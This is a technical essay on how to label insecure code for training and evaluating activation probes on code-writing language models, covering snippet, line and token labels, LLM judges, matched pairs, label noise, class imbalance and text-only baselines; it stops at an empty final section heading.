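A security fix can be used to label the old function vulnerable and the new one secure. These labels can be wrong because a commit that fixes a vulnerability often changes other functions as well, and many datasets label all the old versions vulnerable. *DiverseVul* (2023) describes three common errors. The flaw may be spread over several functions, a function may have changed only to match the repair elsewhere, or the change may be unrelated to security, such as adjusted spacing.

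*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports a manual check of 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each of three datasets. The label was right for 65 functions in DiverseVul, 47 in Devign and 39 in BigVul. The *DiverseVul* paper, using a stricter definition, found that 25% of BigVul's vulnerable labels were right.

With CodeLlama, Shan and colleagues' detector SAGE caught 78% of the functions labelled vulnerable in the BigVul dataset. If only 39% of those labels are right in the test set too, at least half of the functions it caught weren't vulnerable. In that case, SAGE may have learned to recognise functions that appear in security commits, which is easier than recognising flaws.

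The same function can even have contradictory labels. *VulValidate* (2026) combines three datasets and finds that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable are also labelled non-vulnerable.

Careful selection makes labels more accurate. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) finds that 94% of the vulnerable labels are correct in SVEN, a set of 803 vulnerable functions and their fixes. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) grades each label by how clearly the commit identifies the function at fault. It also separates fixed functions from functions in the same file that the commit left unchanged, which are only assumed to be safe. Fixed functions are much harder secure examples than unrelated functions, because they differ from their vulnerable versions by a median of two statements.

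Even when these labels are correct, they describe human-written code, so they are better suited to code review than to studying what a model represents as it writes.

### A language model as judge

A judge can label code in any language without a test or a rule, but it doesn't run the code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* notes that judges' verdicts vary widely with the prompt. Rahman and colleagues compared judges with analysers on a sample of 148 tasks, allowing each method to flag 12% of the secure programs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 21% of the insecure programs, against 18% for the analysers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered yes or no caught 27%.

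Labels can also be consistently reversed for a whole type of flaw. On tasks about checking cryptographic signatures, the Qwen model's answers had an AUC of 0.09 across tasks. It nearly always rated the secure programs as more suspicious than the insecure ones, so a probe trained on those labels would learn the distinction backwards.

Validation is often limited. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge after a pilot check of 36 verdicts. Even if all 36 were correct, the true error rate could still be 8%.

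In *RealSec-bench* (2026), several models vote on whether an analyser's alert is real, and another model makes the final decision. This process can remove false alarms, but it can't find a flaw that never triggered an alert.

If the judge is the model under study, the probe might predict the model's own judgments of the code, including its mistakes. That could be worth measuring, but it isn't evidence about real flaws.

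### Code that does not work

Many generated programs are broken, and their security labels mean little. If a faulty `find_user` crashes before it reaches the database, it would pass a test for leaked records but fail a test for a proper "no such user" reply. Broken output also causes problems for analysers. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), which studies generated C and C++, reports files that didn't compile and files that contained no generated code. An analyser that finds nothing in an empty file would label it secure.

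Three targets that sound alike treat these programs differently:

| Program | "Insecure" | "Insecure but working" | "Not both working and secure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, passes the security test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Works, fails the security test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken, passes the security test | 0 | 0, or dropped | 1 |
| Broken, fails the security test | 1 | 0, or dropped | 1 |

Of Rahman and colleagues' 64,137 programs, 25,363 were broken, 24,279 were working and secure, and 14,495 were working but insecure. A probe could, in principle, perfectly distinguish working programs from broken ones without detecting anything about security.

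- For "not both working and secure", the target that Sternfeld and colleagues used, it would get an AUC of 0.82 by giving broken programs a high score.
- For "insecure but working", with broken programs labelled 0, it would get 0.76 by giving them a *low* score.
- With broken programs dropped, it would get 0.50.

The first two probes would use the same information with opposite signs, and both would look like successful vulnerability detectors. To support a claim about security, researchers should therefore run the functional tests first and compare only working programs. They should also exclude programs they couldn't run, as Rahman and colleagues do. The dropped programs are still useful as a check, because if the finished probe gives them unusually high scores, it may be responding to poor code in general.

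Yan and Yao provide evidence that the choice of target changes what an experimenter extracts from the activations. Besides the security direction they used for steering, they computed a combined direction by contrasting code that was both secure and correct with code that was neither. When they steered the attention heads chosen by causal effect on the cross-site scripting tasks, 17.6% of programs were vulnerable with the security direction and 49.0% with the combined one. The security direction also left fewer vulnerable programs for the other four types of flaw. The comparison isn't exact, because they report each direction at the settings that best balanced security and correctness.

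### Copying the label onto every token

Copying a snippet's label onto every token to get a score for each one can mislabel most of them. In the insecure `find_user`, only five of the 200 tokens form the unsafe expression, from `'"` to the closing `"'"`, so if "insecure" is supposed to describe the token, the other 195 labels are wrong.

The shared opening causes a more serious problem. The two versions are identical for roughly the first 90 tokens, so under the causal mask their activations there are identical too. Those activations are labelled 1 in one version and 0 in the other, and no probe can match both labels. If an activation is labelled 1 in a fraction q of its appearances, the average cross-entropy loss is smallest when the probe outputs p = q. The researcher built the dataset from matched pairs, so q is always 0.5 on the shared opening, and the probe learns to output 0.5 there.

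With many unselected samples from the model, q is the share of programs with this opening that turn out insecure. The copied label still misdescribes the token, but it is a valid target for forecasting whether the finished program will be insecure. A probe trained this way could provide evidence of anticipation if it beat a classifier that reads the same text.

Copied labels also distort the AUC. A probe that locates the flaw perfectly might give the five unsafe tokens a high score and every other token in both versions the same low score. Its AUC would be 0.025 + 0.975 / 2, or about 0.51, if each token were judged against its copied label, but 1.0 if each function were judged by its highest token score.

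Copying a snippet's label to every token doesn't add much data. A thousand functions of 200 tokens each produce 200,000 training rows but still only a thousand independent labels, and longer functions get more weight. Pooling across tokens first and applying the loss once per snippet is usually better, as is training only on the highest-scoring token.

### A probe trained at the end and used everywhere

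In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu and colleagues trained each probe on the activation at the last token of the input, with one label for the whole snippet. The probes score every token that the model generates, but their training did not copy the snippet's label to each token. The data were the vulnerable functions and fixes in SVEN, with about 50 to 150 training examples for each type of flaw. Yu and colleagues trained only one part of the method, a small neural network that computes corrections, on tokens from the changed lines.

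The probes classified 69% to 82% of held-out snippets correctly in Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters when the input also included worked examples of vulnerable and secure code. Accuracy was 66% to 75% when the input was only the code.

During generation, the probes read each new token's activation. If the probe for a type of flaw flags a vulnerability, the system pushes the activation towards secure code. The push shrinks exponentially as the program gets longer. At the `=` in `find_user`, the probe would be classifying an unfinished string, although it was trained on complete functions. Its accuracy on complete functions doesn't show that it works in the middle of a line.

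The best indirect evidence comes from comparing results with and without the probes. CodeQL passed 76.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs without any correction, and 81.7% when Yu and colleagues applied a correction at every token. When they used the probes to choose where to apply it, the pass rate rose to 84.3%, and the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a test of ordinary programming, rose from 77.0% to 82.0%.

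So the probes' decisions may be informative, but they also reduce the total amount of correction, and less correction may do less damage. A fair control would apply the correction equally often, but at random tokens. The same correction slightly lowered security in the other two models, from 83.8% to 83.3% and from 87.8% to 87.5%. Because the correction is strongest at the start of a program, part of any benefit could also come from tokens written long before the vulnerable line.

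### Five hundred insecure snippets

Snippet labels are easy to collect partly because today's open models write so much insecure code. Rahman and colleagues found that 24% to 60% of working programs from 11 open models were insecure, depending on the model, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1-mini. The shares for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 6% and 8%, but these are rough because they come from only 80 tasks. If a share s of working programs is insecure, collecting 500 insecure ones takes about 500/s working programs.

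| Model | Insecure share | Working programs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open model with the highest share | 60% | 830 |
| Open model with the lowest share | 24% | 2,080 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21% | 2,380 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 6,250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6% | 8,330 |

About 60% of all programs in the study worked. At that rate, allowing for broken programs raises the number of samples needed from 2,080 to about 3,400.

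Anyone who can already run the model can generate even 8,330 short programs. Getting enough variety is harder, because insecure programs cluster in particular tasks. If 6% of the programs from 80 tasks are insecure, it could be, in the extreme case, that about five tasks always produce insecure code and the rest never do. Sampling those five tasks a hundred times each would yield 500 insecure snippets, but a probe could separate them from the secure ones by detecting which task they came from. No prompt would produce both secure and insecure programs, so there would also be no matched pairs.

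If 6% of programs are insecure, a researcher who samples one program per task would need about 8,330 tasks with security tests to get 500 insecure snippets. That is more than nine times as many tasks as Rahman and colleagues assembled. If 24% are insecure, about 2,080 tasks would be enough.

Label errors also do more damage as models improve and write fewer insecure programs. Suppose a test catches every insecure program but wrongly fails 2% of the secure ones. If 40% of programs are insecure, about 3% of the "insecure" labels are false. If only 6% are insecure, about 24% of those labels are false. Someone would then have to check the failures by hand before training a probe on them.

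## The case for labelling lines and tokens

Line and token labels record which part of a program is flawed, so a researcher can check whether a probe responds there, which a snippet label doesn't allow. Suppose a probe scores every token of 100 insecure functions. If its scores peak on the unsafe query, the activations there probably carry information about the flaw. If they peak on `import sqlite3`, the probe has more likely learned which tasks are risky.

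A researcher needs the same labels to find out whether activations change before, at or after the flaw, because this requires comparing scores on either side of a marked position. If Wendlinger and colleagues had marked the vulnerable line in a few hundred programs, they could have counted how often the lowest similarity to their security direction fell on that line and compared the result with chance. In `find_user`, a random line would be the vulnerable one 4% of the time, and a random token would fall inside the five-token unsafe expression 2.5% of the time.

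### Four ways to mark the place

Static analysers attach a line number to each alert. Since many alerts are wrong, Rahman and colleagues label a flagged statement as vulnerable only if the alert is for the relevant type of flaw and the program also fails its security test. All other statements in those programs count as secure, as do all statements in programs that pass. They leave out programs that fail the test without a matching alert. The test confirms that the program is insecure, but not that the alert is in the right place. The labels also mainly cover flaws that a pattern rule can recognise.

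Researchers can locate a vulnerability without an analyser by comparing the code before and after a fix and marking the lines that the fix deletes or replaces. However, a fix may also change harmless lines. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) manually inspected commits from three vulnerability datasets. One commit only changed a directory name, but the dataset listed it as a path traversal fix because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix". Another fixed a real flaw but also tidied up a function. They kept 803 pairs of functions. When they trained their system on 15,207 unselected pairs instead, it wrote less secure code and solved fewer ordinary programming problems.

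In a matched pair, the researcher can mark the first token that differs, which works well if one version is a minimal edit of the other. But two samples from one prompt often diverge over something irrelevant, such as whether to call the database cursor `cur` or `cursor`, long before they reach the query. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) gets closer pairs by having GPT-4o write an insecure program and a corrected version together. However, 37.4% of the corrected versions still had security issues. One round of feedback from static analysers lowered this to 12.7%, and three rounds lowered it to 9.4%. After three rounds, though, the programs became over-engineered, which would also add harmless differences to the labels.

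A person can mark places that a comparison misses and ignore changes that don't matter. Marking by hand is slow, so it is better suited to a test set than to training. Even 200 marked programs would be useful. If a method found the flaw in half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about ±7 points, easily small enough to distinguish the result from chance.

### From characters to tokens

Comparing two texts shows which characters or lines changed, but a probe reads tokens. Most tokenizers can output each token's start and end positions in the text, so the usual approach is to mark every token that contains a changed character.

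In `find_user`, the comparison is between these two endings of the query line:

```text
insecure:  '" + username + "'")
secure:    ?", (username,))
```

A character comparison can match the double quotation mark, `username` and the last bracket, since both endings contain them. It marks the token `'"` because half of it changed, along with both plus signs and the closing `"'"`, but it misses `username`. If the tokenizer merges the closing quotation marks with the bracket, the comparison also marks the harmless bracket. One fix is to mark everything from the first changed token in a statement to the last, which recovers all five tokens of the unsafe expression.

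*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) compares lists of tokens instead, using Python's `difflib` library. This marks each token as either changed or unchanged, but models with different tokenizers may get different labels for the same code.

Spaces and line breaks also need a rule, because one token can contain the end of one line and the indentation of the next. Rahman and colleagues assign each token to the statement that contains the first visible character at or after the token's start, so the indentation before a statement belongs to that statement.

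Finally, the researcher has to decide which activation to pair with each label. Using the activation at the unsafe token tests whether the model detects that token, while shifting the labels one position earlier tests whether the model is about to write it.

### SVEN's masks and their successors

He and Vechev made the best-known comparison of label levels in 2023, although they were training a code generator, not a probe. Their method, SVEN, leaves the model frozen and learns two short sequences of vectors. Placing one of these sequences before the prompt steers the model towards secure code, and the other steers it towards vulnerable code. Each token t of a training program has a mask value m_t, which is 1 if the token counts as relevant to security and 0 otherwise. The main loss is

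loss = −Σ_t m_t log P(x_t | x_<t, c),

where x_t is the token, x_<t is the text before it, and c is the sequence that matches the program's label. Only tokens with m_t = 1 contribute. A second term makes the same tokens less likely under the opposite sequence. A third applies to all the other tokens and keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

He and Vechev tried four masks:

| Mask | Tokens with value 1 |
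|---|---|
| Program | All tokens |
| Line | Tokens on changed lines |
| Character | Tokens with changed characters |
| Mixed | Changed characters in the secure version, changed lines in the vulnerable one |

The mixed mask addresses a problem with fixes that only insert text. In one example, the fix adds a call to `markupsafe.escape` around web content. At the character level, the vulnerable version has no changed text, so its mask is zero everywhere and the system learns nothing from it. Marking the whole line makes the mask nonzero, so the system can learn from the vulnerable version too.

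With the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, the program mask gave the weakest control over security and the mixed mask gave the strongest. With the mixed mask, SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%. The program mask leaves no unmarked tokens, so it also switches off the third term of the loss. Losing this safeguard, rather than the coarse labels, could explain some of the program mask's disadvantage.

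*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) describes two later methods. SafeCoder trains a model to make secure code more likely and insecure code less likely. Localized Preference Optimization, from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, trains a model to prefer the secure version of a pair but computes the preference only on tokens that differ. On its own, this led models to write code that doesn't parse, which an analyser can mistake for secure code, so the method adds ordinary training on the remaining tokens of the secure program. If a fix only inserts tokens, the mask for the insecure version is empty, which is the problem SVEN's mixed mask was designed to solve.

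Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, use a second model to mark the tokens that implement a security measure, and give each of those tokens a fixed reward. If the program is vulnerable, they spread the penalty evenly over all its tokens. Spreading the penalty suits missing checks, because nobody has to decide where the absent code belongs. On CWEval, 38.5% of the C and C++ programs were both working and secure, compared with 26.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same base model. For Python, the figures were 54.2% and 45.8%. The gain may not come from the token rewards alone, because their system also learns to detect and repair vulnerabilities before the reinforcement learning starts.

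These studies suggest that local labels help a model learn to write secure code, but they don't show that its activations at the marked tokens represent the flaw.

### Where to mark a missing check

The following function unpacks a zip archive into a folder:

```python
import os
import zipfile

def unpack(archive, dest):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive) as zf:
        for name in zf.namelist():
            if name.endswith("/"):
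                continue
            path = os.path.join(dest, name)
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(path), exist_ok=True)
            with open(path, "wb") as out:
                out.write(zf.read(name))
```

An attacker can put a file called `../../home/alice/.bashrc` in the archive. The function then writes outside `dest` and may overwrite a file that runs whenever Alice opens a terminal. The secure version has two more lines after `path = ...`:

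```python
            if not os.path.realpath(path).startswith(os.path.realpath(dest) + os.sep):
                raise ValueError("Unsafe path in archive")
```

No token in the insecure version is wrong by itself. The label could go in several places, and the causal mask determines what a probe could learn at each one from this pair.

| Place in the insecure version | Same token in the secure version? | Same activation? |
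|---|---|---|
| `zf.namelist()`, where the attacker's file name enters | Yes | Yes |
| `os.path.join(dest, name)`, where the unsafe path forms | Yes | Yes |
| Indentation before `os.makedirs` | Yes | Yes |
| `os` in `os.makedirs`, the first token after the gap | No, it has `if` | No |
| End of `open(path, "wb")`, where the file is opened for writing | Yes | No |

A human reviewer would naturally choose the first two places, but they are poor choices for a probe trained on matched pairs, because identical activations would get opposite labels. The indentation before `os.makedirs` has the same problem within a pair. Across many programs, though, that position is the right place to test whether a model is about to skip a check, because the next token determines whether the check starts there.

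The token `os` marks exactly where the check is omitted, but a probe could distinguish it from `if` without representing anything about security. The end of `open(path, "wb")` is the best place to test whether the model notices the omission. By then, the model has written the dangerous operation without a check, and the current token is the same in both versions. A successful probe must therefore use information from earlier in the program, although that could be as simple as the presence of an `if`.

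Even "the line that the check should have protected" is ambiguous here. `os.makedirs` can already create folders outside `dest`, so the check should protect that line too. A researcher could mark both lines as one region and accept a high score anywhere inside it.

The flaw also starts several lines before it does harm. In a larger program, the file name might arrive in one function and reach `open` in another. Analysers often report the line where the value is used. For missing checks on memory allocation, He and Vechev use a CodeQL query that flags the use of a pointer that may be null, not the `malloc` call that produced it. If a researcher marks both the input and the use, the two marks should count as one flaw. Otherwise a probe that finds only the use will appear to have missed half the vulnerabilities.

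### Finding the flaw by comparing two reviews

Rahman and colleagues compare a security review with a style review to test whether a language model can find the vulnerable statement in a finished program. For both reviews, they instruct the model to output the program unchanged if nothing needs fixing. They first blank out all comments so that a remark such as "prevent path traversal" can't influence the result.

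They don't let the model write its review. Using teacher forcing, they feed in the original program as the reply and record the probability of each token under both instructions. The score for token t is

d_t = log p_style(t) − log p_security(t).

The score of a statement is the sum of its positive d_t values. Subtracting the security reviewer's log-probability from the style reviewer's removes much of the effect of tokens that any reviewer would want to change. In the paper's `eval` example, the security reviewer gives `return` a probability below 1%, mostly because it expects a comment there. The style reviewer also gives it only 2%, so d_t may be only slightly above log 2, or 0.69. For the token after `eval`, the security reviewer's probability is below 1% and the style reviewer's is 51%, so d_t is at least 3.9.

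The same method can find a missing check because inserting code means departing from the original at the next token. In `unpack`, if the style reviewer gives `os` a probability of 90% after the `path = ...` line and the security reviewer gives it only 30% because it rates `if` as more likely, then d_t is log 3, or about 1.1. Once the forced reply contains `os`, both reviewers may give the rest of the statement high probability. The signal for the missing check therefore appears on the `os.makedirs` line.

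The score also has a direct interpretation if the security reviewer makes the same style edits as the style reviewer and starts security edits independently of them. The chance that a security fix begins at this token is then 1 − 0.30/0.90, or 67%.

The main results cover 4,091 insecure programs. The fixed reviewer is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and for self-review each open model reads its own code.

| Ranking method | Vulnerable statement first | In the top three |
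|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9% | 26% |
| Uncertainty of the model that wrote the code | 5% | 26% |
| Self-review | 51% | 81% |
| Fixed reviewer | 58% | 85% |

The fixed reviewer is less accurate on longer programs. It ranks the vulnerable statement first in 98% of programs with three to six statements, but in only 29% of those with 36 or more, where random order would give 3%. On a smaller sample of 398 programs, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the reviewer when asked to name the vulnerable lines, scoring 70% against 54%.

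These figures provide little evidence about missing checks, even though the method can in principle find them. The labels require an analyser alert, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this under-represents flaws caused by absent code. The programs may also include many that don't work, since the labelling rule requires a failed security test but not a passed functional test. If 15% of the 14,495 working but insecure programs had a matching alert, they would account for only about 2,200 of the 4,091.

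A second test takes its labels from pairs of reference solutions instead of analysers. The fixed reviewer ranks a changed line first in 77% of 808 pairs, compared with 27% for random order. But the labels are the lines that the secure version replaces or deletes, so a fix that only inserts a check has no exact label here either. Counting neighbouring lines as correct raises the result to 89% and the random baseline to 61%.

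The method could still reduce the work of human labelling. For flaws like those in the main test, a person who checks the three highest-ranked statements would see the vulnerable one 85% of the time. The method can't show when a flaw registers in a model's activations, because the reviewer has already read the whole program.

### Five positive tokens in two hundred

Token labels are very unbalanced. If 5 of 200 tokens are unsafe, a probe that classifies every token as "secure" is 97.5% accurate but has an AUC of only 0.5.

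A probe can also have a high AUC when most of its alarms are false. Suppose a probe catches 90% of unsafe tokens and wrongly flags 5% of secure ones. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUC is about 0.98. In a function with 200 tokens, five of them unsafe, it correctly flags 4.5 tokens on average and wrongly flags 9.75, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. Researchers should therefore also report what share of flagged tokens are unsafe, or how often the highest-scoring token is part of the flaw.

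Giving unsafe tokens more weight during training reduces how much the secure ones dominate the loss. If each unsafe token counts ten times, the five of them make up about 20% of the total weight instead of 2.5%. The probe's outputs are then too high to use as probabilities, and the researcher has to choose the alarm threshold on separate data with the natural proportion of unsafe tokens.

The tokens are also far from independent. A hundred insecure snippets with five unsafe tokens each provide 500 positive tokens but only 100 independent flaws. A standard approximation for the effective number of examples is

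N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of tokens, k is the number per flaw, and ρ is the correlation between tokens of the same flaw. With N = 500 and k = 5, the result is 167 if ρ is 0.5 and 100 if ρ is 1. If a probe catches 80% of the unsafe tokens, treating all 500 as independent gives a 95% margin of ±3.5 points. With 100 independent flaws, the margin is ±7.8 points. It is wider still if the snippets come from only a few tasks. A simple remedy is to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of tokens.

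The secure labels can be misleading too. After the unsafe query in `find_user`, attention may carry information about the flaw to `row = cur.fetchone()`. That line is harmless, so its tokens are labelled 0, and training penalises the probe for detecting a real signal there. Excluding the tokens after the flaw from training avoids this. The researcher can then score them separately to see how long the signal lasts.

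### Training on the highest-scoring token

It is possible to train a probe that scores individual tokens without marking any of them. The probe assigns a probability p_i to every token i, and the loss uses only the highest:

loss = −[y log p_max + (1 − y) log(1 − p_max)], with p_max = max_i p_i.

Here y is the snippet label. The loss is low for an insecure snippet if at least one token has a high score, and for a secure snippet only if every token has a low score. If the highest score is 0.7, the loss is 0.36 for an insecure snippet and 1.20 for a secure one. At each step, training adjusts the probe using only the snippet's highest-scoring token.

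Matched pairs make this more effective. Any score in the shared opening appears in both versions, so a high score there helps with the insecure version and hurts equally with the secure one. If the highest score of both versions lies in the opening, the combined loss can't fall below 1.39, the loss from guessing. If a token in the insecure version scores 0.9 and nothing in the secure version scores above 0.1, the combined loss is at most 0.21. Training therefore pushes the probe towards tokens after the versions diverge.

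A snippet label doesn't specifically train the probe to find the flaw. In `unpack`, the highest score could end up on `os`, on `open` or on the last bracket. Which token scores highest early in training is also partly luck, and the probe can settle on an accidental difference. The sensible compromise is to train with snippet labels, which are easier to produce, and use a smaller set of hand-marked programs to check where the probe locates the flaw.

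### Probes for fabricated names and dates

The closest tested example comes from factual writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, as a model writes them. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. Every token in an entity took that entity's label.

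The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 (95% interval roughly 71% to 92%). In a test with errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Obeso and colleagues combine token labels with training on the highest score. Their loss is

loss = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_{i∈s} p_i),

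where BCE is the cross-entropy loss, i runs over all tokens, and s runs over the marked entities. Tokens inside an entity have a weight w_i of 10, whether the entity is real or invented, and all others have a weight of 1. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The probe thus starts with a stable signal from every token and later concentrates on the most informative token in each entity. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. The same approach would suit a vulnerable line, where a researcher may know the line but not which of its tokens matters.

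Linear probes on the frozen models reached an AUC of 0.85 on long answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 on those from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for the best measures of the models' uncertainty. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real entities, the probes caught 59% and 65% of the invented ones. These scores cover only marked entities, so they measure how well a probe tells real entities from invented ones, but not how often it wrongly flags the surrounding text. Testing a code probe only on marked lines would likewise leave out its false positives on the other lines.

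Training on short trivia answers, which are easier to label, left the probes about 0.10 AUC behind on long answers. Probes for code could have a similar problem if researchers train them on short snippets and use them on whole files.

Obeso and colleagues also trained versions of their probes that adjust the model slightly to improve detection. When these were applied to text written by a different model, their AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Much of the signal is therefore available to any capable model that reads the text and needn't reflect something that only the writing model represents. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probes with small neural networks and reports better detection, but a more flexible probe wouldn't show whether the signal is specific to the writing model.

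Probing may be harder on code than on factual text. Uncertainty measures detect invented entities fairly well, and on trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B the best one beat the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92). In Rahman and colleagues' programs, however, ranking statements by uncertainty put the vulnerable one first less often than chance would. If entity probes work partly by detecting a model's uncertainty about facts, that signal would not help them on insecure code that a model writes with confidence.

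Obeso and colleagues also found errors that they couldn't attribute to one entity, because the answer falsely linked real people or institutions. In those cases, their system marked a whole phrase. Many vulnerabilities also come from combining harmless parts. `username` and string concatenation are both harmless in other contexts, but combining them in a query is unsafe, so the label has to cover the expression. For `unpack`, an annotator who looks only for wrong text would mark nothing, so annotators would need instructions to mark the operation that needed a check.

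## How to tell anticipating, noticing and encoding apart

Suppose a researcher probes the same programs at three positions and gets an AUC of 0.70 at the end of the prompt, 0.80 just before the unsafe expression and 0.95 after it. The model may have computed something about security between these positions. The information may also have been present from the start, in a form or at a token that the first probe couldn't read. Or the later probes may do better only because their activations are computed from more of the program's text, which at the last position includes the flaw.

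Researchers also disagree about whether a model notices flaws in its own code while writing it. Wendlinger and colleagues believe it often does, while Rahman and colleagues think its security knowledge stays inactive until someone asks for a review. Sandoval (2026) takes a middle position in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, that the model registers the risk but doesn't act on it. A sceptic could argue that no reading position can settle the question, because everything in an activation comes from the text, so a good enough text classifier could always match the probe.

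The sceptic is right about the information. The activation h_i at token i is a fixed function of the tokens x_1 to x_i. If S is the program's security label, then

I(S; h_i) ≤ I(S; x_1, …, x_i),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If noticing meant having information that the text lacks, no model could ever do it. A more useful meaning is that the model has done some of the work of interpreting the code, so that a simple probe can read off a result that a simple text classifier would miss. The evidence is then only as strong as the text classifier that the probe beats.

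### What near-certain text can add

Rahman and colleagues state a limit on how much a stretch of code can add to a prediction of security. Let u be the prompt and the code so far, W the next stretch of tokens, from position a to position b − 1, and Sec(P) the security of the finished program. Let H_t be the entropy of the model's prediction for token t, which is −Σ p log₂ p over all possible tokens. It is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. The limit is

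I(Sec(P); W | u) ≤ E[H_a + H_(a+1) + … + H_(b−1) | u].

The right-hand side is the average total unpredictability of the stretch. A stretch can't contain more information about security for a reader than it contains in total, and text that the reader could already predict contains almost none.

If a model chooses between two possible tokens at each of ten steps and always gives the likelier one a probability of 99.9%, each token has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, and the ten together have 0.114 bits. If the program had an even chance of being secure before these tokens, there was one bit of uncertainty about its security, and the ten tokens can remove at most 11% of it on average.

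A probe's accuracy can still jump across such a stretch, because real probes perform much worse than the ideal probe to which the limit applies. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset lead the model to write `'"` in `find_user` with 98% probability, and the other half lead it to write `?"` with the same probability. Assume that this token determines whether the function is secure. Its entropy given the prompt is 0.14 bits. The best possible probe has an AUC of 0.98 just before the token and 1.00 just after it. If a real probe goes from 0.70 to 0.99, new information can explain only a small part of the rise. The earlier text had already made the outcome almost certain, but the probe couldn't detect this from the activations before the token.

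The outcome may be easier to read because the model did more computation, or because the code now spells out what the prompt only implied. In the second case, the model could recognize the outcome even if it couldn't have predicted it. The entropy limit doesn't distinguish these cases, so the researcher needs a baseline given the same text.

At temperature 0 the prompt determines the model's output, so every entropy in the formula is zero. No stretch of code then gives an ideal reader new information about security, so any rise in a probe's score happens because the information becomes easier to read. This applies to the probing experiments of Sternfeld and colleagues.

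Rahman and colleagues say that the limit doesn't apply to their reviewing model, because it reads the finished code instead of the writer's token probabilities. Strictly, the inequality holds for any reader that has already extracted all the information in u, and the reviewer hasn't. It can't predict from the request alone that the writer will use `eval`, so seeing `eval` in the program gives it new information, even if the writer was nearly certain to put it there. The same is true of a probe, so activations can still mark a flaw in code that was written confidently. Across whole programs, the writer's uncertainty predicted insecurity with an AUC of 0.61. On CWEval the AUC was 0.47, which means that confident programs were slightly more often insecure there.

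### Baselines that see only the text

The simplest baseline is a classifier that counts tokens and short sequences of tokens. Its input should be exactly the text that the probe's activation depends on, which is the prompt and the code up to the reading position. Within one type of flaw, a few tokens can reveal a lot about whether code is vulnerable. For example, a call to an `escape` function is a strong hint that a web page resists cross-site scripting. Yan and Yao point out that vulnerable programs share no surface tokens, unlike texts that express a sentiment or a refusal, but this may be true only when all types of flaw are taken together.

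The safer control is to train the text classifier first, then add the activations and measure how much its score on new tasks improves. Subtracting a known confounder from the activations, as Di Cicco did with prompt length, is weaker because it only deals with the confounder the researcher thought to measure.

A researcher can also choose test cases that defeat token counting. Consider a function that should grant access only to live sessions, where a session is valid exactly when it hasn't expired:

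| Condition for granting access | Secure? |
|---|---|
| `if session.valid:` | Yes |
| `if session.expired:` | No |
| `if not session.valid:` | No |
| `if not session.expired:` | Yes |

Each of `not`, `valid` and `expired` appears once in secure code and once in insecure code. A classifier that sums a weight for each token gets an AUC of exactly 0.5 on these four lines, whatever the weights. A probe trained on other programs that still ranks these lines correctly must be using information about how the tokens combine. The lines must stay out of the training data because a classifier that takes longer sequences as input could memorise them.

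The model's lowest layer provides a second baseline, with the same number of dimensions and the same training procedure as the real probe. Before the first layer runs, a token's vector in a model such as Llama depends only on which token it is. Write E(v) for the starting vector of vocabulary item v, and n_v for the number of times it appears in a snippet of T tokens. A linear probe on the average starting vector computes

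w · (1/T) Σ_i E(x_i) + b = Σ_v (n_v / T) (w · E(v)) + b.

The lowest-layer probe is a token-counting classifier in which each token's weight is w · E(v). A higher layer's score is interesting to the extent that it exceeds the lowest layer's. This comparison is less useful if the researcher reads a single position. Chat formats usually end every prompt with the same marker, so a lowest-layer probe at the end of the prompt scores exactly 0.5, even when the prompt's wording reveals the label. A prompt-end probe should therefore be compared with a classifier that sees all the words of the prompt.

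For the third baseline, the researcher feeds the same text to another model of similar ability and trains a probe on its activations. If this probe works equally well, any competent model can pick up the signal by reading the code, and the signal isn't specific to the model that wrote it. Lbath and Amini ran their detector on three models and got test accuracies of 58.9%, 59.5% and 60.0%. Combining two of the models raised accuracy only to 60.7%. People wrote all of the code in that test, so it didn't compare a model that wrote the code with one that only read it.

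Lbath and Amini also report that their probes rarely reverse a matched pair, marking the fix as vulnerable and the original as safe in only 2.3% to 3.0% of cases. They suggest that the probe detects the vulnerability rather than surface features that the two versions share. Shared features can't explain correct rankings, but surface differences between the versions, such as length or an added `if`, could. The paper has no text-only baseline to rule this out.

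Another model's activations are most useful as a baseline before the flaw. The next token depends on the weights of the model writing the code, so if that model anticipates its choice, its activations should predict the choice better than the other model's do. After the flaw, there is no reason to expect this advantage, because the other model could notice the flaw just as well.

### A signal in the early layers

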